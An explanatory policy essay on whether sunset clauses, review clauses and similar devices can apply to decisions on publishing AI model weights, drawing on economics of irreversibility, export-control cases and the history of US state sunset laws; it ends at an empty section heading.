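# Sunset clauses and scheduled re-review for decisions on releasing AI model weights

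## What are model weights, and what is a sunset clause?

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, power, permission or restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) reports that English statutes contained such clauses by 1500, and legislatures have since attached them to taxes, anti-terrorism powers and pandemic restrictions. A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model can publish its weights, which are the numbers that make the model work, or keep them on its own machines. A sunset clause could apply to that decision too. Most of the difficulty in applying sunset clauses to AI models arises because a company cannot take back weights it has published, whereas parliaments can usually repeal what they enact.

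### Weights and the ways of sharing them

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples until the outputs suit the developer's purpose, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without repeating the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

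A model's weights are stored as a set of computer files. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta published, has about 405 billion weights and needs 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, or 810 at two. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) says the chips needed to run it cost $200,000 or more, though users can also rent them. A model with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer.

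Most people who use AI never handle weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the provider's servers. This is called hosted access. The provider can monitor use, limit it, block an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. Users must send their data to the provider, which may change the model without telling them.

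An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People can run one on their own hardware without sending their data elsewhere, and can keep using the same version for as long as they like. The developer doesn't see how they use it. Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, though the press often calls their models "open source".

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next three levels offer it through a single application, through an API, or through an API that also lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). At the fifth level, anyone can download the weights for free. The two most open levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers,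 or widen access in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it released the weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation.

### What nobody can take back

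Bengio and colleagues write, "Open-weight model releases are irreversible." Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them once they are published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also draws its critical boundary at the point where weights become public.

A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can delete a model from its pages. This deters casual users, but people who already have the files can post them elsewhere or pass them on directly. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, described in a 2024 report as designed to evade control by any one party. Download numbers can be large, and *Open Technical Problems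 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives more than 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Published models are also harder to repair. When a provider fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix, but a corrected version of a published model reaches only those who choose to install it.

A developer can decide later to publish weights it has withheld, but it can't reverse a release. This asymmetry has limits. Thieves could release a closed model's weights without the developer's consent, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Delay can also do harm that a later release doesn't undo, since a laboratory that needed a model in March may get little from it in November. And after publishing a model, a developer can still change a few things, such as the licence for later versions.

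### Four devices that people confuse

Legislators and regulators can make a decision provisional in several ways, and they use the terms for these loosely. The European Court of Auditors examined 34 EU laws adopted from mid-2014 to the end of 2016 for *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) and found a review clause in 32 of them. The wording varied so much that the auditors often could not tell what kind of review the law required, and the EU institutions had no agreed definition of a review clause.

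A sunset clause sets a time when all or part of a law will expire. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) says that temporary and permanent laws formally differ in their default rules. A permanent law continues until the legislature repeals it, while a temporary one lapses unless the legislature extends it. Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 contained a common form of sunset clause. Three of its sections were to lapse after the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament following 31 December 2006, unless both Houses passed a resolution to extend them.

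A review clause creates a duty to re-examine a decision by a set date, but does not itself end the decision. Under the UK's *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*, ministers who regulate business through secondary legislation must generally include such a clause or explain publicly why it would be inappropriate. The UK government's *Statutory Guidance under s.31 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act* (2023) makes clear that the review must be published, not just started, by the deadline.

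Conditional approval is permission given on incomplete evidence, on the condition that more evidence follows. The required follow-up study is called a confirmatory study. Drug regulators are the best-known users of conditional approval.

A trigger is an event that brings a review forward from its scheduled date. AI developers already make similar promises, known as if-then commitments, in which they name the safety measures they will take once a model reaches a defined level of capability. Tse and colleagues recommend something closer to a trigger, saying that developers should test a model again whenever its training data, its design, the tools it can use or the way they release it changes materially.

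A hypothetical ban shows how the four differ. Suppose that, starting on 1 January 2027, an authority bans a developer from publishing the weights of a model named Heron because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The ban is a hold, a decision not to publish for the time being. The authority could attach any of these clauses to it.

| Device | Clause in the invented rule | If nobody acts | With the opposite default |
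|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The ban ends on 1 January 2028 unless the authority renews it. | The developer may publish from that day. | The ban continues until the authority decides. |
| Review clause | The authority must re-examine the ban and publish its findings by 1 January 2028. | The ban stands, and the authority has failed in its duty. | The ban ends if no findings appear. |
| Conditional approval | The developer may offer hosted access to Heron now, provided it delivers a study of misuse by 1 October 2027. | Hosted access continues without the study until the authority stops it. | Hosted access ends on 1 October 2027. |
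| Trigger | If anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the authority must decide again within 30 days. | The ban stands after 30 days. | The ban ends after 30 days. |

The default on expiry, meaning what happens if the date passes without a decision, matters more here than what the clause is called. If a sunset clause keeps the old ban in force until the authority decides on renewal, lawyers would still call it a sunset clause. But if the authority never decides, the ban never ends, just as under a review clause. Similarly, a review clause that ends the ban when the deadline is missed is effectively a sunset clause. The default also determines who has to act. Supporters of the ban must get it renewed in time if it lapses by default, whereas the developer must persuade a busy authority to reconsider it if it continues by default.

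With weights, letting a ban lapse by default is much more dangerous than letting a permission lapse, because publication can't be undone. If the authority forgets about Heron, the ban lapses on 1 January, the developer publishes on 2 January, and a renewal on 3 January comes too late. If the authority instead forgot to renew a release permission, an authorisation to publish, before the developer had used it, it could grant the permission again a week later and the developer would have lost only a week. The conditional approval in the table covers hosted access only for the same reason. If it had covered publication, the authority could still fine a developer that never delivered the study, but withdrawing the permission would not recover the copies already downloaded.

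### Who decides, and what is at stake

In most places the developer, not a public authority, decides whether to release a model's weights, based on its own tests and tolerance for risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a planned US government review of advanced models would be voluntary and would exclude open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for the review. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of risk management into law.

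One reason to publish model weights is research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which an ordinary API does not provide, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's safety claims. Another reason is competition, because firms, universities and countries that could not afford to train a leading model can build on one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has made this argument to American lawmakers, citing lower AI costs across industries, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Publishing weights can also protect privacy, since a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending patient records to an outside company. Local control also matters to communities whose languages commercial developers neglect, and to security teams that want to examine and adapt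 their own defensive tools.

However, releasing weights also allows misuse that the developer can't see or stop by blocking an account. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can train the refusals away. More ambitious safeguards try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite attacks that reversed leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The largest models still require expensive hardware and considerable skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

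It is harder to judge how much of the possible harm is due to a particular release. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The NTIA compares a release with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with weights that are already public. If a hacker can get the same help in finding flaws from a substitute, meaning another published model, publishing Heron adds little risk. The NTIA also cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more, a point that advocates of release sometimes omit.

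Marginal risk has another weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than two units of risk, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds one more unit. Every release is allowed, but the total risk rises by ten units. Bengio and colleagues warn of this compounding, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

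### Why a temporary decision appeals

An estimate of marginal risk can also go out of date, sometimes within months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If Heron matched the best closed models when the ban began, and that lag held, an open-weight equivalent might be available within a year. The ban would then keep Heron from legitimate users while doing little to stop malicious ones. A permission to release can also become outdated if the developer delays the release and others meanwhile find a cheap way to adapt similar models for harmful use.

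Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A decision with an end date is an obvious response. Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because they create set times to bring in better information and make it easier to experiment and adjust. Molloy and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the fields where lawmakers have lacked the data to choose a lasting rule and can proceed by combining a sunset clause with a review clause.

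The NTIA observed that most research on what models can do uses models that developers have already released. Evidence that would justify withholding a model may therefore appear only after its release. A temporary hold avoids that outcome but also limits the evidence available for the review. Before the hold expires, somebody has to gather evidence from hosted use, from outside testers with full access to the weights, and from experience with comparable models that are already public.

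## If published weights cannot be recalled, what can still expire?

An expiry date can end a ban, a permission or a duty, but it can't delete weights that people have already downloaded. A sunset clause therefore has to apply to something else. Before publication, that could be a hold on release, an unused release permission, or the general rule for which models a developer may publish. After publication, it could be the hosting of the model, the developer's continuing duties, or permission to release later versions.

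### Before publication

A hold is the easiest of these to make temporary, because the developer still has the only copies. When the ban on the hypothetical model Heron ends, its developer is free to publish the weights but might keep them private for commercial reasons. Heron is still as good at finding software flaws as it was a year earlier, but publishing it may have become safer because software companies have fixed the flaws it would find, similar models are already public, or testers have learned that the original fears were exaggerated. If none of this has happened, the hold has only postponed the risk.

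In the United States, free-speech law may also affect how an authority can impose a hold. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

A developer might one day hold back only part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to train models so that selected capabilities are confined to separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. If it worked for a model like Heron, the developer could publish everything except the flaw-finding module, and the expiry date would apply only to that module.

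An unused release permission needs an expiry date because the tests behind it can become outdated. Suppose an authority clears a model for publication in January and the clearance lapses in July. A developer that hasn't published by then has to test the model again, against whatever methods of stripping safeguards people have invented since. Copies published in June would stay in circulation after the lapse, much as farmers kept spraying existing stocks of the weedkiller dicamba after an American court struck down its approval. The expiry date also gives a developer that expects to be refused in July a reason to publish before then.

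The general rule can expire without any decision about a particular model. In 2024 the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights "at this time" and to keep monitoring the risks (Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024). That advice was open to revision, but no date was set for revising it.

A rule can also be written so that its coverage changes without a review. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the controls exempted weights that were already public. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Whenever somebody published a stronger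 open-weight model, the closed models below it would therefore have become exempt automatically. This was never tested, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the wider rule containing these controls. BIS formally rescinded that rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Changing a general rule affects only later decisions. Models published under a lenient rule remain public after it expires, while holds based on a strict rule may end with it, depending on how they were drafted.

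Tse and colleagues propose a general rule that sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone had stripped its safeguards or retrained it to do harm, and the developer can publish its weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, so the developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted researchers, or offers hosted access while it evaluates a release. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological threats or cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues take these lines from an earlier framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model until it has re-evaluated the model, with no deadline for doing so.

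A model's zone can change even if the model does not. Tse and colleagues set the threshold by comparing a model's danger with society's capacity to absorb harm, which depends on factors such as software security and whether companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. As those defences improve, a red model could become yellow, and its developer could release it in stages. A published green model could turn red if someone discovers a dangerous use that the tests missed. For that case, Tse and colleagues propose only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by platforms, cloud companies and others around the model.

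### After publication

An authority could license websites and cloud companies to host Heron for a year at a time. If it let the licence lapse, the websites would have to delete the files and the cloud companies would have to stop running the model for customers. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips could still run it, so the effect of a lapse would depend heavily on the model's size. Few people own the hardware for a model with 405 billion weights, so many of its users would lose access, whereas users of an 8-billion-weight model could keep running it on their own computers.

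Websites would also have to recognise altered copies. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload modified versions. A developer can embed a hidden "fingerprint" in the weights to help trace such versions, but a determined user can remove it.

Letting a developer's duties after release expire reduces protection, because the developer no longer has to carry them out. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers of openly licensed models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, attack them in tests, and track and report serious incidents. A developer can't watch private copies, but it can monitor modified versions on public sites and look for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. Permanent duties could leave a small company looking after a ten-year-old model that hardly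 anyone runs, but if the duties ended after two years, thousands of businesses might still rely on a model with nobody responsible for warning them about a new flaw. Ending the duties doesn't change how many copies are in use, so it makes more sense to end them when use has fallen than after a fixed number of years.

Letting permission for later versions expire gives an authority more influence, because the developer still controls the weights of a published model's successor. If a permission covers the whole Heron family and lapses after the first release, the developer has to apply again before publishing Heron 2. This matters most when capabilities are improving quickly and people want the newer version. However, the lapse doesn't stop outsiders from training the original Heron further. If Heron 2 corrects a dangerous fault, the lapse can also leave users with the faulty model.

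The weights themselves may eventually be able to expire. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting a model's weights and managing the keys inside the chip, so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption. Whoever controlled the keys could stop issuing them on a set date. Nobody has demonstrated this for a leading model. A model that needs continuing permission to run would also lack much of what attracts people to open weights.

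### What a delay is worth

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for decision-makers who don't mind risk.

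The averages are wrong because they leave out what the planner might learn. A planner who keeps the forest this year can still build the road if the forest turns out next year to have little value, but can't undo cutting it down if it turns out to have been precious. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when the outcome is uncertain and the delay allows someone to learn more about it.

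A two-period example shows how this applies to weights. Publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 in each period. The model has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, and a harmful model causes a loss of 80 in the second period if its weights are public. Testers will know whether the model is harmful by the end of the first period.

Releasing now is worth 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 80) = 4.

Waiting brings nothing in the first period. In the second, the developer publishes only if the model has proved safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

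An analyst who ignored learning in a cost-benefit analysis would compare releasing now, worth 4, with never releasing, worth 0, and recommend release. If the analysis includes the option to wait and learn, waiting is the better choice.

Economists measure quasi-option value in two ways, which give different results here. The OECD subtracts the value of the better immediate commitment from the value of waiting, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning. In the latter case, releasing in period two would be worth 10 − 16 = −6 on average, so the developer would do better to withhold the model, for a value of 0. On this measure, the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8. The OECD figure is the developer's gain from waiting instead of making the best immediate choice, while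 Fisher's is the value of the information once the developer has decided not to release yet.

In this example, a hold during which nobody learns anything is a mistake, because it is worth 0 and immediate release is worth 4. If the tests might not settle whether the model is harmful, waiting is better only if the chance that they will is above one half. If the probability of harm is below one in seven, the developer should publish at once, even though it could learn more by waiting. Between one in seven and one in four, an analysis that ignores learning favors release, while one that includes it favors waiting.

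All of this depends on the size of the possible loss, which is probably the hardest number to estimate. If the loss were 40 instead of 80, releasing now would be worth 12 and waiting would still be worth 8. The OECD describes a similar finding from a study of Costa Rican forests, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries.

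*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### When somebody else publishes

The example so far assumes that the developer alone decides whether the model becomes public. Now suppose that a rival will publish an equal model after the first period, whatever the developer does or learns. Releasing now is still worth 4, because a second copy of the same capability adds neither benefit nor harm. If the developer waits, it gives up the first period's benefit of 10, and the rival's model then has an expected value of 10 − 16 = −6 in the second. Tests may show that the model is harmful, but the developer can't prevent the loss by withholding its own.

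| | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else publishes | 4 | 8 |
| A rival publishes an equal model after period one | 4 | −6 |

In most real cases, the rival's release is uncertain. If its probability is q, waiting is worth 8 − 14q, which falls below 4 once q exceeds about 29 percent. A hold can therefore be worthwhile even if a rival might publish, provided the chance of it doing so before the tests finish is below that level. So how quickly rivals catch up limits how long a hold is worth keeping.

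A hold might still help when the rival is certain to publish, for two reasons the example leaves out. First, a dangerous model might do damage as soon as it appears, but the example puts all the harm in the second period. If the harmful version would also cause a loss of more than 50 in the first period, waiting would be better than releasing, because it would at least avoid that loss. Second, defenders could use the delay to prepare. If they had hosted access to the model during the hold and reduced the later loss from 80 to below 30, waiting would again be better.

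Treating the rival's release as fixed has a further problem. Two developers might each publish because they expect the other to, and end up with 4 when they could have had 8 by both waiting. An authority that could hold back both models would solve this, but many pairs of rivals don't share one. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models. At almost exactly the same time, according to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR), the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models.

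### Can the law still reach a published model?

The example also assumes that nobody can reduce the harm once the weights are out. If someone can, the case for holding a model back is weaker. Suppose there is no rival, and at the start of the second period an authority learns that a published model is harmful and bans its hosting. The ban ends the model's legitimate use, worth 10, but prevents 30 of the 80 in damage. Releasing at the start is then worth (0.8 × 20) + 0.2 × (10 − 50) = 8, the same as waiting. If the ban prevents more than 30, it is better to release immediately and rely on the ban.

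MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is fairly optimistic about such bans. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, he calls for the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment, whether their weights are open or closed. He argues that to use a banned open model, people would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law applies to all of these.

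MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. He replies that governments still ban guns and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws. He says a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary businesses wouldn't want to look for them.

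MacCarthy overstates how much bad actors depend on these companies. Mistral distributed a model through BitTorrent in 2023, and a group with its own chips doesn't need a cloud provider. But Peng's objection doesn't show that a ban would be useless. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on the kind of harm. If the worry is that many people will use a model for fraud or fake images, making it inconvenient to obtain could prevent much of the damage. But a ban that deters 95 percent of users might prevent almost none of the damage if one skilled team could use the model to design a biological weapon. A ban also affects lawful users most, because they are the most likely to obey it.

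MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach companies and servers abroad. He proposes cooperating with other countries, especially China, on narrow shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also require any model sold in the US to comply with American safety rules, which he thinks would give Washington more leverage when negotiating with other countries.

Opponents of other restrictions sometimes agree with him that intermediaries matter. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, but it also says the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

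Export controls restrict sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. Applying them to open models would require developers to check who their users were, which Just Security argues would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control when they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints".

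A government can act quickly on hosted access. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The government later removed the controls. The order's legal basis was contentious because, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department had previously maintained that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. But the order shows that withdrawing or restoring access to a hosted model is much easier than reversing a decision to publish weights.

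Computing power is another possible point of control. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, data centres abroad need a licence for advanced American chips if they use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. A government can grant such licences for a limited time, and refusing to renew them could slow the arrival of the next powerful open-weight model. It would do little about a model people have already downloaded and can run on their own chips. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, doubts that export controls can still determine who leads in AI.

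If a published model proves dangerous and neither hosting bans nor chip controls stop the people misusing it, the remaining option is to protect their targets. Software companies can fix the flaws the model finds, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Open weights can help with this work, but Tse and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new capabilities.

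## Do expiry dates make legislatures look again?

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the Federalist Papers, writing that Congress would have to debate regularly whether the country still needed an army, and vote on it publicly. Gersen treats this as an early argument for temporary laws. Legislatures have since tried expiry dates on various laws, including bankruptcy and gun control laws, with mixed results.

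### Learning and bargaining power

Legislators who act soon after a disaster often know little about the risk, and the public may be overestimating it. Gersen argues that if their law ends after three years, they can decide again with more evidence and calmer voters. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, because legislators who discover that they were misled can punish them at the next renewal. But Gersen concedes that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

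An expiry date also changes who has to win a vote. Repealing a permanent federal law normally requires both houses of Congress and the president to agree, so any one of them can keep the law in force by refusing. If the law is temporary, any one of them can end it by refusing to renew it. Elbridge Gerry made a similar point in the First Congress, during a debate over whether an import tax should have an end date.

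Renewing a temporary law takes time and political effort, but Gersen points out that defending it before it expires can take less effort than defending a permanent law. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for its repeal in the second year. But the end of a ten-year law is so distant that interest groups will at first lobby as if the law were permanent.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that recurring deadlines mostly help politicians extract support from people who need a renewal. A threat to let a tax break lapse is more credible than a threat to repeal it, because a lapse requires no action. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who liked temporary tax breaks because "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". When a staff member asked why Congress didn't make them permanent, one member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!"

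Renewals may not bring politicians more in total than a permanent law would. Gersen values a law that brings a group a benefit of v every year forever at v/(1 − δ), where δ is what the group would pay today for a dollar next year. If v is $1 million and δ is 0.95, a permanent tax break is worth $20 million to an industry and a ten-year one is worth about $8 million. An industry that pays $8 million at the start of every decade pays a total of $20 million in present value, the same as it would for a permanent tax break.

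Kysar gives several reasons why politicians might still collect more. Campaign finance laws limit what a donor can give at one time, so repeated deals can bring in more than a single large one. Companies may also put too much weight on immediate benefits. Her evidence comes largely from tax law and includes many anecdotes, but the incentive would exist elsewhere. If a hold on the hypothetical model Heron came up for renewal every six months, its developer and any rival that benefited from the hold would have a reason to lobby each time.

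Gersen and Kysar disagree least about new risks. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit them best, and Kysar's presumption against such laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments. But she doubts that the public usually overreacts to a new risk, because people dislike costs that are certain and immediate and so may demand too little regulation of an uncertain, distant danger.

### What happened in the American states

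In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law, under which state agencies closed automatically unless the legislature renewed them. Common Cause, a campaign group, promoted the idea elsewhere. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* counts 36 states that had adopted such laws by 1981, with reviews every four to twelve years. By January 1989 the states had closed 325 public bodies under them. But states were also creating new bodies, and Florida created 104 while closing 90.

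Twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990. Daniels cites a survey by Richard Kearney, who found that most of these states had legislatures poorly equipped for the reviews. Part-time legislators with few expert staff struggled to evaluate so many agencies. Yet earlier research had found that sunset laws appealed most to weak legislatures like these, which wanted more control over the state bureaucracy.

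*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five states that had repealed their sunset laws and three that had never had one. Its count is hard to compare with Daniels's, partly because its definition is broader and includes states that attach expiry dates to particular laws.

Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. Most agencies there close after 12 years unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the review that precedes the bill. The agency writes a report on itself, then the commission's staff collect confidential comments from the public, investigate the agency and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to propose. The legislature then debates a bill for that agency. If no bill passes,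 the agency has up to a year to wind down.

The staff begin by asking whether Texas still needs the agency. They also apply criteria set by law, such as whether the agency duplicates another's work, whether it could do its job with fewer restrictions on the public and, more recently, how it oversees its own use of AI. The commission has 134 bodies to review over 12 years, or about 22 every two years.

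Few Texas agencies close after a sunset review. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has carried out 603 reviews since 1977 and abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 for every 100 reviews. It abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. In 2025, for example, the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but moved the lottery to another department.

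Baugus and Bose found similar results elsewhere. They collected 505 recent reviews from 11 states, and the states closed the agency or ended the law in 104 of them, or 21 percent. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed no agencies and ended no laws in the years examined.

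Even these figures may overstate what the deadlines achieved. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who guessed in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations that they would have repealed anyway. But a review can change an agency without closing it. Maryland kept regulating electrolysis, a method of hair removal, but replaced the electrolysis board with a committee under the state's nursing board after deciding that the profession had become too small to support its own. In Texas, 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law.

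The Texas deadline has also threatened agencies that legislators wanted to keep. In 2009 the bill to continue the Department of Transportation failed, and the legislature had to hold a short special session to save it, according to the Texas Comptroller. A state can reverse that kind of accident within weeks. If a hold on model weights lapsed in the same way, a special session might come too late because the weights could already be public.

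### Do the reviews save money?

The Texas commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. The commission is assessing its own work, and its estimate depends on an assumption about what Texas would have done without the reviews.

Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used state spending and employment data to look for a wider effect. He found that states with sunset programmes spent less while providing more services. The effect was strongest in states that reviewed all their agencies, and he attributed it to closer supervision of officials, not to closing agencies. But in his simple comparison of average spending, as quoted by Baugus and Bose, the difference between states with and without sunset laws was small enough to be due to chance.

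A more recent study reports a far larger effect. Ryan Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, summarises his work with Tanner Jones covering about 60 years. They compared how states' economies changed after adopting sunset laws with changes in other states over the same period. Adoption was associated with a rise of about 27 percent in economic output per person within ten years, mostly in the first five. The record accompanying their data, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), gives an estimate of 59.8 percent.

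Neither number is believable as the effect of reviewing state agencies. The savings Texas claims over four decades are tiny beside an economy that produces more than $2 trillion a year. The method also assumes that, without sunset laws, the adopting states would have grown at the same rate as their comparison states. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas all adopted their laws in 1976 or 1977, shortly before oil prices soared, and the Trans-Alaska Pipeline opened in 1977. Oil could account for part of the apparent gain. Quandt reports that the average effect becomes much smaller when he and Jones exclude poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show negative effects.

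Quandt's explanation for why the gains fade is more plausible than the size of the gains he reports. He suggests that the first reviews clear a backlog of useless agencies, and the surviving agencies then learn how to get through a review. He recommends making expiry a real threat by requiring a vote for every renewal and avoiding automatic extensions.

Most of this research concerns agencies, and there is less on whether reviews reduce the number of regulations. In 2012, Russell Sobel and John Dove compared regulatory review in all 50 states. According to a summary by the John Locke Foundation, they found little evidence that it mattered which part of government did the reviews.

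### When the date passes and nothing changes

Congress often gives a programme legal authority for a fixed number of years through a law called an authorisation of appropriations, and funds it through separate laws. When the authorisation expires, Congress can keep funding the programme. Every year the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress, counts how often this happens.

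| Fiscal year | Authorisations that had already expired | Of these, number still linked to funding | Funding that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,118 | 422 | $461 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The 2026 figures come from CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), and the 2024 figures come from CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reported the 2022 figures and added that about 44 percent of the expired authorisations had lapsed more than ten years earlier.

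Congress still votes on funding for these programmes, so they still get some of its attention. But a budget vote is not the review that the expiry date was meant to force. These dates resemble review clauses more than sunset clauses, because the programmes continue if Congress misses them. Kysar's general explanation is that Congress polices its own rules and can get around them whenever it wants.

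### When a law lapses by accident

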